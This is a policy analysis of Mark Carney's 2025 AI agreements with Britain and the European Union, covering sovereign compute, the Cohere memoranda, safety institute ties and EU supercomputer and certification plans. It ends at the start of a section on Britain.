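# Mark Carney's AI agreements with the United Kingdom, the European Union and other allies

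## Canada's position in AI and Carney's middle-power strategy

In June 2025, three months after becoming prime minister of Canada, Mark Carney reached two agreements with allies that covered artificial intelligence (AI), one with the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, in Ottawa on 15 June and one with the leaders of the European Union (EU) in Brussels on 23 June. In the UK government's *Joint statement* (2025), Carney and Starmer agreed to explore cooperation on "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure" and to strengthen ties between their AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. They also announced memoranda with Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses and governments. In the EU statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada's office published, both sides said they intended to link their supercomputers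 and collaborate on "AI factories", the EU's name for centres that give companies and researchers supercomputer time, data and support. Canada and the EU also concluded a Security and Defence Partnership that day.

Neither statement is mainly about AI, and most of the AI clauses express intentions. They matter because Carney wants Canada to depend less on the United States, and Canada depends on it heavily in AI. American companies own most of the compute (the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI systems) that Canadians rent. The alternative is called sovereign AI, meaning models and compute that a country or its trusted partners control, so that no outside government or company can cut off access.

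"Control" can mean several things here: where the machines stand, who owns them, or whose law binds the owner. The technology-policy think tank ITIF, in *From Sovereignty to Control*, warns against settling for the first. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data, so a Microsoft data centre in Quebec is Canadian by location and by little else. (All sums below are in Canadian dollars unless another currency is named.)

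### What Canada had when Carney took office

Canada's strength was research. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues at the University of Toronto showed that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, was viable. Yoshua Bengio's work in Montreal contributed to next-word prediction and to attention, which lets a model give some parts of its input more weight than others. Today's language models rely on both. In 2017 Canada became the first country with a national AI strategy. But *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026), from the Council on Foreign Relations, recounts that American companies did most of the commercialising by buying Canadian research ventures and intellectual property and hiring the people. Carney made the same complaint in New York in September 2025, in remarks published on the Prime Minister of Canada's website. He said that Canadian universities produce some of the largest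 numbers of AI and computing graduates in the world, and "unfortunately, most of them go to the United States."

Official figures are more favourable. *Canada to drive billions in investments to build domestic AI compute capacity* (2024), a press release from the Canadian government's industry ministry, credited the country with 10% of the world's top-tier AI researchers, the second-highest number of any country. It also reported more than $8.6 billion of venture capital for AI in 2022, nearly 30% of all venture capital activity in Canada. These figures cannot show how much of the resulting business stays in the country. Canada had few large AI companies. Cohere, founded in 2019, was the best-funded Canadian developer of language models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*, and it is the only AI company named in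 the Carney–Starmer statement.

Canada's weakness was infrastructure. Guillaume Beaumier, a political scientist writing in Policy Options (2025), estimated that five American companies held 60% of the Canadian cloud market in January 2025. Microsoft and Google together had 93% of the market for office software. Canada had ten machines on the June 2024 list of the world's 500 most powerful supercomputers, none of them in the top 100, which left it behind France, Germany and Britain. Global News (2026) later reported the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project's finding that Amazon (42%), Microsoft (31%) and Google (12%) hold 85% of Canada's public cloud market, compared with 66% worldwide. These three are known as hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies that own most of the world's rented compute. The two estimates presumably define the market differently, so the gap between them doesn't measure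 growth. From 2021 to September 2025, the federal government spent almost $1.3 billion on American cloud services, most of it with Microsoft.

Ottawa had begun to respond before Carney arrived. Justin Trudeau's government put $2 billion over five years into its 2024 budget for compute, and on 5 December 2024 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched the Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy to spend it. The strategy has three parts:

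- Up to $700 million goes to companies and consortia that build or expand commercial AI data centres in Canada, through a competition called the AI Compute Challenge.
- Up to $1 billion goes to public machines.
- Up to $300 million, the AI Compute Access Fund, helps smaller Canadian companies pay for compute.

The public billion is the part closest to sovereign AI in the strict sense. The *Canadian Sovereign AI Compute Strategy*, from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), requires the main supercomputer to be Canadian-owned and located in Canada. The OECD (2026) gives its budget as up to $705 million. Up to $200 million more is for quickly expanding existing public machines, and the rest is for a small secure facility for government and industry, whose purposes include national security work. Progress has been slow. The government did not open applications to build the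 supercomputer until April 2026, sixteen months after the launch (Government of Canada, *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity*, 2026), so the programme was still a budget and a plan when Carney negotiated in June 2025.

Canada also had no AI statute. In 2022 the Trudeau government had tabled the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which would have set requirements for "high-impact" AI systems but left the definition of that term to later regulations. David Lametti, a former justice minister who is now ambassador to the United Nations, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the bill was "edging more towards the European model". Critics found it vague and complained that the government had drafted it with little public consultation. The act was part of C-27, a larger privacy bill that died when Parliament was prorogued on 6 January 2025 (DLA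 Piper, *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again*, 2025). That left a voluntary code for developers of generative AI and the new Canadian AI Safety Institute.

### The agreements Carney inherited

Before June 2025, Canada had four arrangements to cooperate with Britain and the EU on AI, and only one included funding.

The oldest of these agreements is the Digital Partnership with the EU, launched on 24 November 2023. Under the terms in ISED's *Canada – European Union Digital Partnership*, cooperation is voluntary, creates no legal rights or obligations and has no financial implications, and each side bears its own costs. On AI, the two sides planned to compare their regulatory approaches, exchange information on the risks of generative models and coordinate positions in bodies such as the G7. They would also explore whether each could accept the other's product certification. Much of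 this assumed that both would soon legislate. The EU passed its law, but Canada's bill died, so by 2025 Canadian officials had no AI law to compare. A council of ministers was supposed to steer the partnership and meet every year. According to the European Commission's *European Union and Canada Strengthen their Digital Partnership*, it first met in December 2025, in Montreal, two years after the launch.

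Champagne and the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed two memoranda of understanding on 31 January 2024. Such memoranda state shared intent and normally create no legal duty. One covered science and technology in general, according to the Government of Canada's *Dual memorandums of understanding cement Canada–UK science and innovation ties* (2024). The other covered compute. In the UK government's *UK-Canada cooperation in AI compute* (2024), the two ministries named four areas to explore: access to computing capacity for researchers and industry, the environmental cost of data centres, joint research projects, and training. They left resources and timing to later "co-development work" and stated that the memorandum was not binding and carried no financial obligations. In November 2025, the Digital Research Alliance of Canada, which manages computing for Canadian researchers,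 and Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, EPCC, followed it with another memorandum, agreeing to work together on large-scale compute (EPCC, 2025).

The third arrangement, dated 20 May 2024 in the UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024), linked the two countries' AI safety institutes, although Canada had yet to announce the details of its own. It is more concrete than the compute memorandum. Under ISED's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the institutes would second staff to each other, and the British institute would share its priority access to a national AI computing facility with the Canadians for joint research. The ministers also promised to work toward a full memorandum on AI safety, so the "partnership agreement" that Carney and Starmer announced a year later looks like the next step in an existing plan. In 2024 the two institutes also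 intended to run a research programme with their American counterpart, so the partnership was not yet a hedge against Washington.

Canada's association with Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, is the exception in that it commits money. Champagne and the EU's research commissioner, Iliana Ivanova, signed the agreement on 3 July 2024. According to the European Commission's *Canada joins Horizon Europe programme* (2024), it covers Pillar II, which funds large collaborative projects, and lets Canadians take part on equal terms with their EU counterparts. It costs €99.3 million, about $147 million, over four years, according to Larder's *Canada's Association to Horizon Europe has been Formalized* (2024). The association proved useful in June 2025, when the EU and Canada named Horizon Europe as the route for expanding access to supercomputers.

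Compared with these four, the new elements in 2025 were the discussion of sovereign infrastructure, the plan to link supercomputers, the direct involvement of a Canadian company, and a different motive.

### The strategy in Carney's own words

Carney came to power during a trade dispute with the United States, after Donald Trump had imposed tariffs on Canadian goods and talked of annexing the country. Policy Magazine's *From Reliance to Resilience* describes his government's negotiations with Washington through 2025 over steel, aluminium, cars, lumber and defence procurement. Carney first responded at length in public in a speech at the Munk School in Toronto, which the Atlantic Council dates to 9 June 2025, six days before his meeting with Starmer.

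Carney's argument about defence also covered the economy and relations with allies. In the text on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, he said the United States "is beginning to monetize its hegemony" by charging for access to its markets while contributing less to the common defence. He said Canada should stop sending three quarters of its defence capital spending to the United States. It should also build up its own economy, diversify its commerce "with reliable partners", and seek integration among like-minded countries that favoured "mutual support over mutual dependency". He argued that middle powers, meaning countries with substantial resources and influence that cannot set the terms of world politics alone, had to take part in decisions that would otherwise be made at their expense. Two weeks later, at the EU summit, he applied the idea to trade. Agence Europe's *EU signs security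 and defence partnership with Ottawa* quotes him as saying that Canada would build business relationships with reliable partners who shared its values, "and it starts here."

AI had only a small part in this. In the Munk speech, Carney mentioned it as a subject for a new defence research bureau and as an industry that military spending might help.

Speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations in September, Carney listed three responses to what he now called "a rupture": strength at home, resilience through diversification abroad, and, according to the official transcript, a "variable geography". He settled on the phrase "variable geometry" for forming different coalitions for different issues instead of one fixed bloc. His examples were Ukraine, the Arctic, the Middle East and critical minerals. He mentioned AI as something Canada was good at but did not include it among the coalitions.

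Carney set out the full version of his middle-power strategy on 20 January 2026 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, seven months after the agreements with Starmer and the EU. The government titled the speech *Principled and pragmatic: Canada's path*; the forum's transcript is Carney's *Davos 2026* (2026). Carney argued that for decades countries like Canada had put up with trade rules that the strongest countries ignored when it suited them, because American power also supplied open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security. He said that this bargain is over, and that great powers now use economic integration as a weapon, with "tariffs as leverage" and "supply chains as vulnerabilities to be exploited". In his view, a country tied into such a system cannot keep assuming that the ties benefit both sides.

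Carney understood why countries want to be self-sufficient, but he opposed each pursuing it alone because "a world of fortresses will be poorer, more fragile and less sustainable". He proposed that countries treat autonomy as insurance and share its cost. He argued that a middle power bargaining alone with a dominant state "negotiates from weakness" and ends up competing with its neighbours to be the most accommodating.

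Carney then pointed to Canada's domestic measures, which were tax cuts, fewer barriers between provinces, a doubling of defence spending by the end of the decade and a trillion dollars of investment in fields that included AI. Abroad, he cited the partnership with the EU and, by his count, twelve other trade and security deals in six months. The Prime Minister of Canada's account of the trip notes that he had also concluded a partnership with China days earlier. Under his approach, a government can sell farm goods to China while reserving AI cooperation for democracies. In his one sentence on the AI coalition, he said Canada was cooperating with "like-minded democracies" so that it would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyper-scalers".

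For Canada the two options largely overlap, because the hyperscalers it rents from are American and subject to American law. Carney most likely wanted to avoid dependence on any dominant supplier, whether a state or a company. Lametti said more plainly in November 2026 that Canada does not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border."

It is hard to know how much of this Carney had in mind in June 2025. He already wanted to diversify, had complained about American hegemony, and had put his name to the phrase "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure". But he did not present an AI coalition as a third option beside hegemons and hyperscalers in any of the pre-Davos speeches quoted here. The June agreements are better read as diversification that happened to include AI than as the first steps of a worked-out AI doctrine.

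### Why AI suits such a strategy

AI fits the Davos argument better than most industries do, partly because of cost. A developer pays to train a model once, and the finished model can serve ten countries as well as one, with only the running costs rising. Partners who split the training bill each pay a fraction and still get the whole model. Compute is harder to share, because when a laboratory in Montreal uses an hour of supercomputer time, one in Munich cannot use it. Sharing can still be worthwhile, since training a large model requires a large machine, and users from several countries keep it busy. But somebody has to decide who gets the hours. The EU does this through EuroHPC, a joint undertaking that buys supercomputers with pooled EU and national money and shares access to them.

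The cost of AI infrastructure makes it unattractive for Canada to develop AI alone. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that Meta has committed $13 billion to one data centre in Alberta, more than six times the budget of Canada's entire public compute programme. Brookings argues in *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve "meaningful technological agency". That is a much lower standard than parity, and probably the right one for judging Carney's agreements.

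The other reason is that whoever controls the supply can withdraw it. Rented compute and models that run on the provider's servers are continuing services, which the provider can stop overnight, unlike a machine it has already delivered. In 2025 Beaumier gave examples from related fields: Microsoft cut off services in Russia because of EU sanctions, and Meta blocked news in Canada in response to a law requiring it to share revenue with publishers. He doubted that Washington would ever ban particular digital services in Canada. The risk looked less remote a year later. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare described in *The Many Open Questions* (October 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations calls this the "Mythos kill-switch" moment and lists it, with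 the trade war, among the pressures on Canadian policy.

Owning compute protects against that, but Canadian-owned capacity will be smaller than what the hyperscalers rent out and is likely to cost more. Money spent on machines also cannot be used to help businesses adopt AI. Sharing compute with allies lowers the cost but brings back some of the dependence, because a Canadian company training its model on a European supercomputer needs the Europeans to keep giving it access. Carney is betting that they will be slower than Washington to use that access as leverage.

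## June 2025: the agreements with Starmer and with the European Union

Carney and Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, met in Ottawa on 15 June 2025. The UK government's *Joint statement between the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom* (2025) sets out what they agreed. It has two parts, a "Growth and Innovation Partnership" with eight headings and a defence and security partnership with five. AI has its own heading in the growth part and also appears under trade and under national security.

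### The statement with Britain

Under the AI heading, the leaders promised to "deepen and explore" work on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) to support national security. They named a partnership agreement between the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the UK AI Security Institute, and two memoranda with Cohere, but no system, project or budget.

The institutes had still not concluded the agreement that ministers promised in 2024. On 30 July, Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, announced that the Canadian institute would give $1 million to the British institute's Alignment Project, which funds research on making advanced AI reliable and responsive to human oversight. He did not present the contribution as a result of the June statement. It is a small share of the project's total backing, which the Government of Canada (2025) put at $29 million. The coalition of backers includes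 Amazon Web Services, the cloud arm of one of the hyperscalers Canada wants to rely on less.

Under the national security heading, the governments would explore research partnerships to close "gaps in AI security", which presumably means protecting AI systems from attack and misuse, and to "evolve AI models to support national security", which means having the state use such systems. They would also develop secure communications products and cryptography together.

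The statement covers sovereign AI under trade. The leaders set up an Economic and Trade Working Group to tackle barriers to market access, extend existing arrangements to areas such as digital trade, and explore cooperation on critical minerals and "sovereign artificial intelligence infrastructure". The headline of Reuters' *Canada, UK agree to establish trade working group, expand defense collaboration* (2025) suggests that this group was the main news of the day. The group had six months to report to the two prime ministers, which made sovereign infrastructure the only AI item in the statement with a deadline. The prime ministers did not promise to publish anything. They also did not define "sovereign", so the phrase could cover anything from a shared state-owned supercomputer to a private data centre merely located in one of the two countries.

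Three further headings concern technology that AI uses or that governments run on:

- On semiconductors, the two countries would run industrial research projects in chip design, new materials and photonics, which uses light to carry or process information. Neither country manufactures the advanced chips that train large models, so this would do little about that dependence for years.
- On quantum technology, they committed to developing secure transatlantic communications that could connect their national systems and serve banks and telecoms companies.
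- On digital public infrastructure, the shared systems on which online public services run, they would develop standards, "policy levers" and common technology components together. They did not specify which components.

Carney's office left all three out of its own summary of the meeting, but included the working group, the AI work for national security, the institutes and Cohere (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025).

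The leaders gave figures for only two items, $14.8 million for joint biomanufacturing research and $5.7 million over five years for a Common Good Cyber Fund, which supports civil society groups at high risk of digital repression from abroad. They gave no figure for AI. Since both sums are modest, the most likely explanation is that officials had projects ready to announce in those fields but not in AI.

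### The memorandum with Cohere

The next day, the British government published its agreement with Cohere, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025). It covers four subjects, mostly through the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The department and Cohere will explore how civil servants could use the company's tools, for example to reduce administration or analyse health data, and may build pilots with two of the government's in-house technology teams. Cohere will support two fellowship programmes, one that teaches AI skills to researchers in other fields and one that brings AI researchers from abroad to work in Britain. It may also do research with the AI Security Institute on the risks of new model capabilities, technical safeguards and society's resilience. In defence, the two sides will exchange good practice and look for ways to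 adopt AI responsibly. This work might include "informing the development of policy positions", which would give Cohere some influence on the policy of a possible customer.

Most of this is conditional, phrased as things the parties "could", "may" or "might" do. The firmest undertaking is Cohere's, to give the fellows access to its latest models and expert support. The government promises to collaborate, but offers no money, contract or computing time. The closing lines say the memorandum is voluntary, is not legally binding and "does not prejudice future procurement decisions", so Cohere has no right to a sale and British departments can still buy from its competitors. Cohere still benefits, because running a pilot inside a department teaches a company what that department needs before it bids for a contract.

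The memorandum is also vaguer than the leaders' description of it. Carney and Starmer wrote that Cohere would expand its presence in the UK under it, but the memorandum sets no target for offices, jobs or investment. It refers only to the company's "ongoing and future commitment" to Britain. In June 2026, Cohere (2026) announced a London office for up to 100 people, almost three times the size of its existing space. It listed the memorandum among several developments behind the move, including acquisitions in Europe, so the British government deserves at most part of the credit.

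The two governments put one private company, Cohere, at the centre of their agreement because Ottawa had already invested in it. In March 2025 Canada finalised a contribution of up to $240 million to Cohere's $725 million compute project, the first award from the AI Compute Challenge (Government of Canada, 2025). That commitment gave Ottawa good reason to help Cohere find customers, and a British endorsement helps. Canada signed its own memorandum with the company on 19 August (Government of Canada, *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence*, 2025). Solomon later told The Logic, a Canadian business news site, that such memoranda were "a signal" and "leading toward contracts".

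Cohere's product also suits a government that worries about losing access to AI models. For *Cohere had contract with Canadian cyber intelligence agency, documents reveal*, Hemmadi (2025) obtained a 2024 briefing note for Trudeau showing that the Communications Security Establishment, Canada's cyber intelligence agency, had bought the company's services. According to the note, customers can run the models on their own premises, "air gapped" from the original model. The customer then controls the working copy, and neither Cohere nor a foreign government can stop it remotely. The Logic identifies fear of such a shutdown as one of the forces behind sovereign AI in Canada and France.

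Hemmadi reports, however, that to train new models Cohere will spend the federal $240 million on capacity in a data centre that CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, is building in Canada. The Government of Canada's *Strategic Response Fund* places the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, with Cohere as anchor tenant. Cohere and the site are Canadian, but CoreWeave is American, so the US CLOUD Act would presumably apply to it. Cohere is a Canadian alternative to the big American AI companies, but it isn't independent of the United States, where it was also seeking customers at the time through a firm that helps software companies meet US Defense Department requirements.

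Britain had less at stake, because Starmer's government was adding a supplier rather than replacing the Americans with a Canadian one. *Government Departments* (2026), a written answer by Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, lists five companies with which the British government has signed AI memoranda: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Cohere and Anthropic. All except Cohere are American or, in DeepMind's case, American-owned. In a second answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Narayan responded to a question about whether the memoranda with OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had measurable deliverables. Narayan gave examples of joint work but no targets, and the Cohere memorandum has no targets either.

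Cohere had sought this attention. BetaKit found that the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was registered to lobby Ottawa on subjects that included Canada's part in the G7 summit and providing expertise to the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Public-sector customers would help Cohere, whose annualised revenue had reportedly just reached US$100 million, about US$350 million less than it had forecast to investors in 2023. BetaKit asked both Cohere and Carney's office whether any money came with the Canadian memorandum, but neither answered before publication. When it announced the deals, Cohere (2025) promised better government services and "national sovereignty", although the British memorandum does not contain the word "sovereignty".

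Gomez has since argued more generally for this kind of support, telling Fortune (2026) that democracies cannot each build every layer of AI at home and should "back champions and not spread our bets". His own company, Cohere, is one of the likely champions. His premise is close to Carney's case for sharing costs, and he is right about the expense. But backing one champion concentrates the risk. If Cohere falls too far behind its American competitors, or an American company buys it, its government customers would have to look for another supplier, and there are few.

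### The summit with the European Union

Between the two meetings, Carney hosted the G7 summit at Kananaskis, Alberta, which Trump left early, as Tidey, Armangau and Corlin (2025) report in *EU and Canada forge closer ties with new defence and trade partnership*. On 23 June he met António Costa, president of the European Council, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, in Brussels. Their joint statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published, has 22 paragraphs and a long annex of planned actions. Most of it concerns Ukraine, the Middle East, trade, defence and climate.

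The leaders wanted closer industrial cooperation in AI and other fields to support "strategic autonomy", and intended to maintain a secure transatlantic supply chain for AI, supercomputers and semiconductors. On digital policy, the two sides intended to collaborate on AI factories, link their high-performance computing and do more joint research on AI. In the annex, they also said they would expand cooperation on access to high-performance computers through Horizon Europe.

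These clauses bear most directly on Canada's shortage of compute, but the leaders did not specify a machine, a number of computing hours or a date. "Link" could mean a fast connection for moving data between centres, a joint system for allocating time, or permission for each side's researchers to apply to use the other's machines. Canada had little to offer until it built its own large public supercomputer, so for the first few years most of the benefit would have to go to Canada, which would contribute its researchers and, later, its own machine in return.

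Canada and the EU intended to align their "frameworks and standards" to develop trustworthy AI and make online platforms safer and more inclusive. They also wanted digital identities and credentials to be interoperable, so that a person or company could use a credential from home to prove their identity across the Atlantic. They would also work towards mutual recognition of certificates for AI and cybersecurity products, partly through a protocol to CETA, their trade agreement, which has applied provisionally since 2017.

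Certification is the most practical of these. Under the CETA protocol, approved bodies on each side can test products against the other side's rules, and the other side accepts the results. If this were extended to AI, a developer in Toronto could have a Canadian laboratory check its product against EU requirements instead of paying for a second assessment in Europe. Canada wouldn't need to copy the EU's AI law. Aligning whole regulatory frameworks is a larger step, and because only the EU has an AI law, Canada would have to make most of the changes. Carney's government did not seem eager to do so. BetaKit had reported that Solomon was wary of overdoing regulation, though he also described the bill that died in January as "not gone".

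The annex also describes the two sides as "launching work towards" a Digital Trade Agreement to complement CETA. Tidey and colleagues reported that they had "officially launched negotiations", but the European Commission's *EU and Canada sign security and defence partnership at 20th summit* (2025) says only that the leaders agreed "to work towards" such an agreement. EEAS's *EU-Canada relations* (2025), a factsheet from the EU's diplomatic service, uses similar wording. In June 2025, the two sides had therefore only decided to prepare a negotiation. Tidey and colleagues expected the agreement to make data flows easier and to deepen cooperation on AI, platform regulation, cybersecurity and standards. The EU had already signed similar agreements with Singapore and South Korea, despite warnings from privacy advocates about personal data. The proposed agreement with Canada had the clearest prospect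 of becoming binding law of all the digital items on the Brussels agenda.

The leaders left follow-up to regular meetings of senior officials and to the Digital Partnership Council, which had yet to meet. The statement specifies no amount of money for any of its AI clauses. Costa was bolder in *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference*, where he promised that the two sides would "join forces in the global race" for AI.

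### AI in the Security and Defence Partnership

Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, signed the Security and Defence Partnership on the EU's behalf, according to the EEAS's *Security and Defence*. The leaders described it as a "high-level political framework". Its main practical attraction for Canada was that it was a first step towards SAFE, the EU's €150 billion loan programme for buying arms. SAFE required a second agreement.

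There is very little about AI in it. The text, as it appears in the Government of Canada's *Security and defence partnership between the European Union and Canada*, mentions AI in four of its 63 paragraphs, by the numbering in the Council of the European Union's *Security and Defence Partnership between the European Union and Canada* (2025):

- Paragraph 30, on cyber issues, provides for more regular exchanges on cyber threats, on AI and on each side's policies.
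- Paragraph 40, on arms control, has the two sides exchange views on the responsible military use of AI and on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human operator.
- Paragraph 45 is the whole of the section on emerging and disruptive technologies. It is one sentence long and promises exchanges on the security and resilience of such technologies, including international efforts to govern AI in defence.
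- Paragraph 60 includes AI in a list of fields that have "gendered aspects".

The cyber provisions are somewhat stronger. The EU and Canada will share tools and best practices against malicious cyber activity, and coordinate their diplomatic responses and their help to partner countries building up their defences. They will also consult on threats to digital networks and discuss how terrorists misuse new technologies. They agreed only to talk about AI itself, and the partnership has no joint AI research, testing or procurement, and no budget for any. Officials review the partnership in a yearly Security and Defence Dialogue.

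### How the two agreements compare

Carney seems to have sought security cooperation from Britain, and compute, rules and trade from the EU. The wording of the two statements mostly supports that reading. In the statement with Starmer, the frontier AI work and the research partnerships are explicitly for national security, and even the Cohere memoranda "reflect ongoing collaboration" on AI tools in security and intelligence. The EU statement covers supercomputers, standards, certificates and supply chains, and its AI clauses include no named role for either side's safety experts.

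It fits less well in two places. The British statement includes sovereign infrastructure, the item closest to Carney's later strategy, but as a trade matter. The British agreement is also hard to describe as one about safety testing. Testing is part of the two institutes' work, but Carney and Starmer did not mention testing AI models, and the British memorandum with Cohere begins with productivity in public services.

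The difference has a lot to do with the partners themselves. The European Commission runs trade policy for the whole EU and helps pay for its supercomputers, while national security remains with the member states. Britain has its own AI Security Institute and belongs with Canada to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing group that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. The leaders said they would strengthen their security cooperation partly through that group and through NATO. The security work with Britain is therefore useful to Canada but does little to reduce its reliance on the United States. The European compute clauses could reduce that reliance if the two sides carried them out.

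The table sorts the AI provisions by their status at the end of June 2025. "Funded" means that the leaders attached money to the item, and "signed" means that there was a document specifically about it. "To be negotiated" covers items that need a further agreement or common rules, and "to be explored" covers anything looser.

| Class | Provision | Partner | Status at the end of June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
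| Funded | None | – | No sum for AI in either statement |
| Signed | British memorandum with Cohere | UK | Published 16 June; not legally binding |
| To be negotiated | Agreement between the AI safety institutes | UK | Announced without a date |
| To be negotiated | Canadian memorandum with Cohere | UK | Announced; signed on 19 August |
| To be negotiated | Aligned frameworks and standards for trustworthy AI | EU | Intention only |
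| To be negotiated | Mutual recognition of AI product certification | EU | Partly through an existing CETA protocol |
| To be negotiated | Digital Trade Agreement | EU | Preparatory work agreed |
| To be explored | Frontier AI for national security | UK | No project named |
| To be explored | Research on AI security and on models for national security | UK | No project named |
| To be explored | Sovereign AI infrastructure | UK | Working group to report within six months |
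| To be explored | AI innovation and AI factories | EU | Intention only |
| To be explored | Linked supercomputers | EU | No machine or date named |
| To be explored | Access to supercomputers through Horizon Europe | EU | Existing programme; no new money |
| To be explored | Industrial cooperation and a secure supply chain for AI | EU | Intention only |
| To be explored | Joint AI research | EU | Through existing programmes |
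| To be explored | Exchanges on AI in cyber policy, military use and defence governance | EU | In the signed Security and Defence Partnership; talks only |

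## July to December 2025: the memoranda with the EU, the UK, Germany and others

### Canada's memorandum with Cohere

The Canadian memorandum with Cohere was the first to be completed of the AI items that Carney and Starmer left open in June 2025. Solomon signed it on 19 August with Joël Lightbound, the minister responsible for procurement. The Government of Canada said the two sides would "explore opportunities" to use AI across the federal public service and to build Canada's commercial ability to use and export the technology. The announcement mentions no payment or contract.

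Lightbound's involvement suggests that ministers had government purchasing in mind. He hoped the memorandum would help make the government "a strong market for Canadian AI solutions", and he wanted to explore how "sovereign AI" could strengthen public services. He seems to have used "sovereign" to mean that the supplier is Canadian. That definition doesn't specify who owns the machines the models run on, and Cohere's federally funded training capacity will be in an American company's data centre.

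In June, the two prime ministers had said in a joint statement, published by the UK government, that Cohere would work with the Canadian AI Safety Institute under the Canadian memorandum and develop its commitment to building data centres in Canada. Neither task appears in Ottawa's August press release on the memorandum, which covers the civil service and exports. Either the tasks were dropped over the summer, or officials left them out of the press release.

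### The first EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council

Most of the other agreements date from 8 and 9 December, when Canada hosted the G7's industry, digital and technology ministers in Montréal. On the first day, Solomon and Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, chaired the first meeting of the Digital Partnership Council. They also signed two memoranda, one on AI and one on digital credentials.

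The AI memorandum is largely about getting organisations to use AI. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada and the European Union to deepen their collaboration on artificial intelligence* (2025), it also covers frameworks, standards, skills and scientific cooperation. The Government of Canada's *Joint Statement of the first meeting of the Canada-European Union Digital Partnership* (2025) lists healthcare, manufacturing, energy, culture, science and public services as example sectors, and joint workshops and exchanges of policy ideas as methods. The ministers also wanted to help smaller companies with skills, access to compute and turning research into products.

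Faster adoption doesn't make Canada less dependent on the United States, because most Canadian hospitals and factories will probably rent AI from the American companies that already dominate the market, unless Canadian or European capacity grows at the same time.

Solomon and Virkkunen promised to collaborate on the "deployment, access and use" of large European and Canadian AI infrastructure. They no longer mentioned the leaders' June plan to link supercomputers, and they included AI factories only in a list of existing strategies with which the two sides would align their work. EEAS's *EU–Canada Digital Partnership Council* nonetheless lists AI factories and supercomputers among the fields in which the meeting produced "concrete deliverables". That is generous, since the ministers gave no more detail than the leaders had. Access is still more useful to Canada than a link, because a researcher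 in Montréal needs permission to run jobs on a European machine more than a faster connection to it. Canada took this further by joining EuroHPC in 2026.

The ministers planned to explore developing advanced AI models together "for the public good". These would mainly be digital twins, which are detailed simulations of real places or systems, for weather forecasting, wildfires, floods and reconstruction. These simulations would not replace the general-purpose language models that Canadians get from American companies. The two sides would also explore joint research closer to such models, on new AI architectures and on agentic systems, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They also planned a dialogue on data spaces (pools of data that organisations share under common rules) for developing large models. For funding, they pointed to Horizon Europe, which Canada had already joined.

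The ministers' plans for aligning regulation were slightly less ambitious than the leaders' had been in June. The leaders had intended to align their frameworks and work towards mutual recognition of AI certificates. Solomon and Virkkunen planned only "exploratory talks" towards "potential future" recognition of each other's test results, and spoke of making their regimes interoperable "while working independently". Solomon had told BetaKit in the summer that the government did not plan to revive Canada's old AI bill, though it might reuse parts of it. The EU's position had also changed, and both sides now talked about simplifying regulation. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Ontario, told The Canadian Press that Canada was not going to "just adopt European regulations wholesale", as CFJC Today's *Canada wraps up G7 tech ministers’ meeting after signing EU, U.K. deals*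 (2025) reports.

The practical work on standards is an exchange of information between the Standards Council of Canada and the two main European standards bodies. Governments will also compare their regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Work on standards can matter because companies often build to technical standards long before legislators agree on laws. The ministers also gave safety experts a role that they had lacked in June's EU statement. The Canadian AI Safety Institute and the EU's AI Office would deepen their contacts and might cooperate on more detailed research.

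The ministers declared a shared interest in sovereignty over "technology, data, and digital infrastructure", which covers nearly every kind of control. Their specific plans were to share methods for expanding sovereign infrastructure, reducing the environmental impact of data centres and giving industry and academia access to compute. They committed no money.

### The memorandum on digital credentials

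The second memorandum covers digital identity wallets, which are apps that hold official documents such as a licence or diploma, and trust services such as electronic signatures. Before a German employer can rely on a Canadian engineer's digital diploma, each side's software must be able to read the other's credentials, and each government must accept that the other's issuers checked the facts properly.

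The memorandum provides for a forum where the two sides will test technology together, choose common uses and plan pilots, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Union and Canada signed memorandum of understanding on digital credentials*. Mutual recognition of credentials would come later, if at all. The 2023 Digital Partnership text published by ISED already called for "concrete pilot projects", so progress has been slow. The DGC, the Canadian body that runs the forum, describes joint use cases and testing as the next step.

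Some of the difficulty is domestic, because provinces issue many of the documents that a digital wallet would hold and Ottawa cannot carry out Canada's side of the memorandum alone. DIACC, a Canadian digital identity association, welcomed the memorandum in its *Statement on Canada-EU Digital Credentials and Trust Services MOU* (2025) but asked how quickly it could bring about coordination within Canada.

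### Britain: public services, chips and quantum

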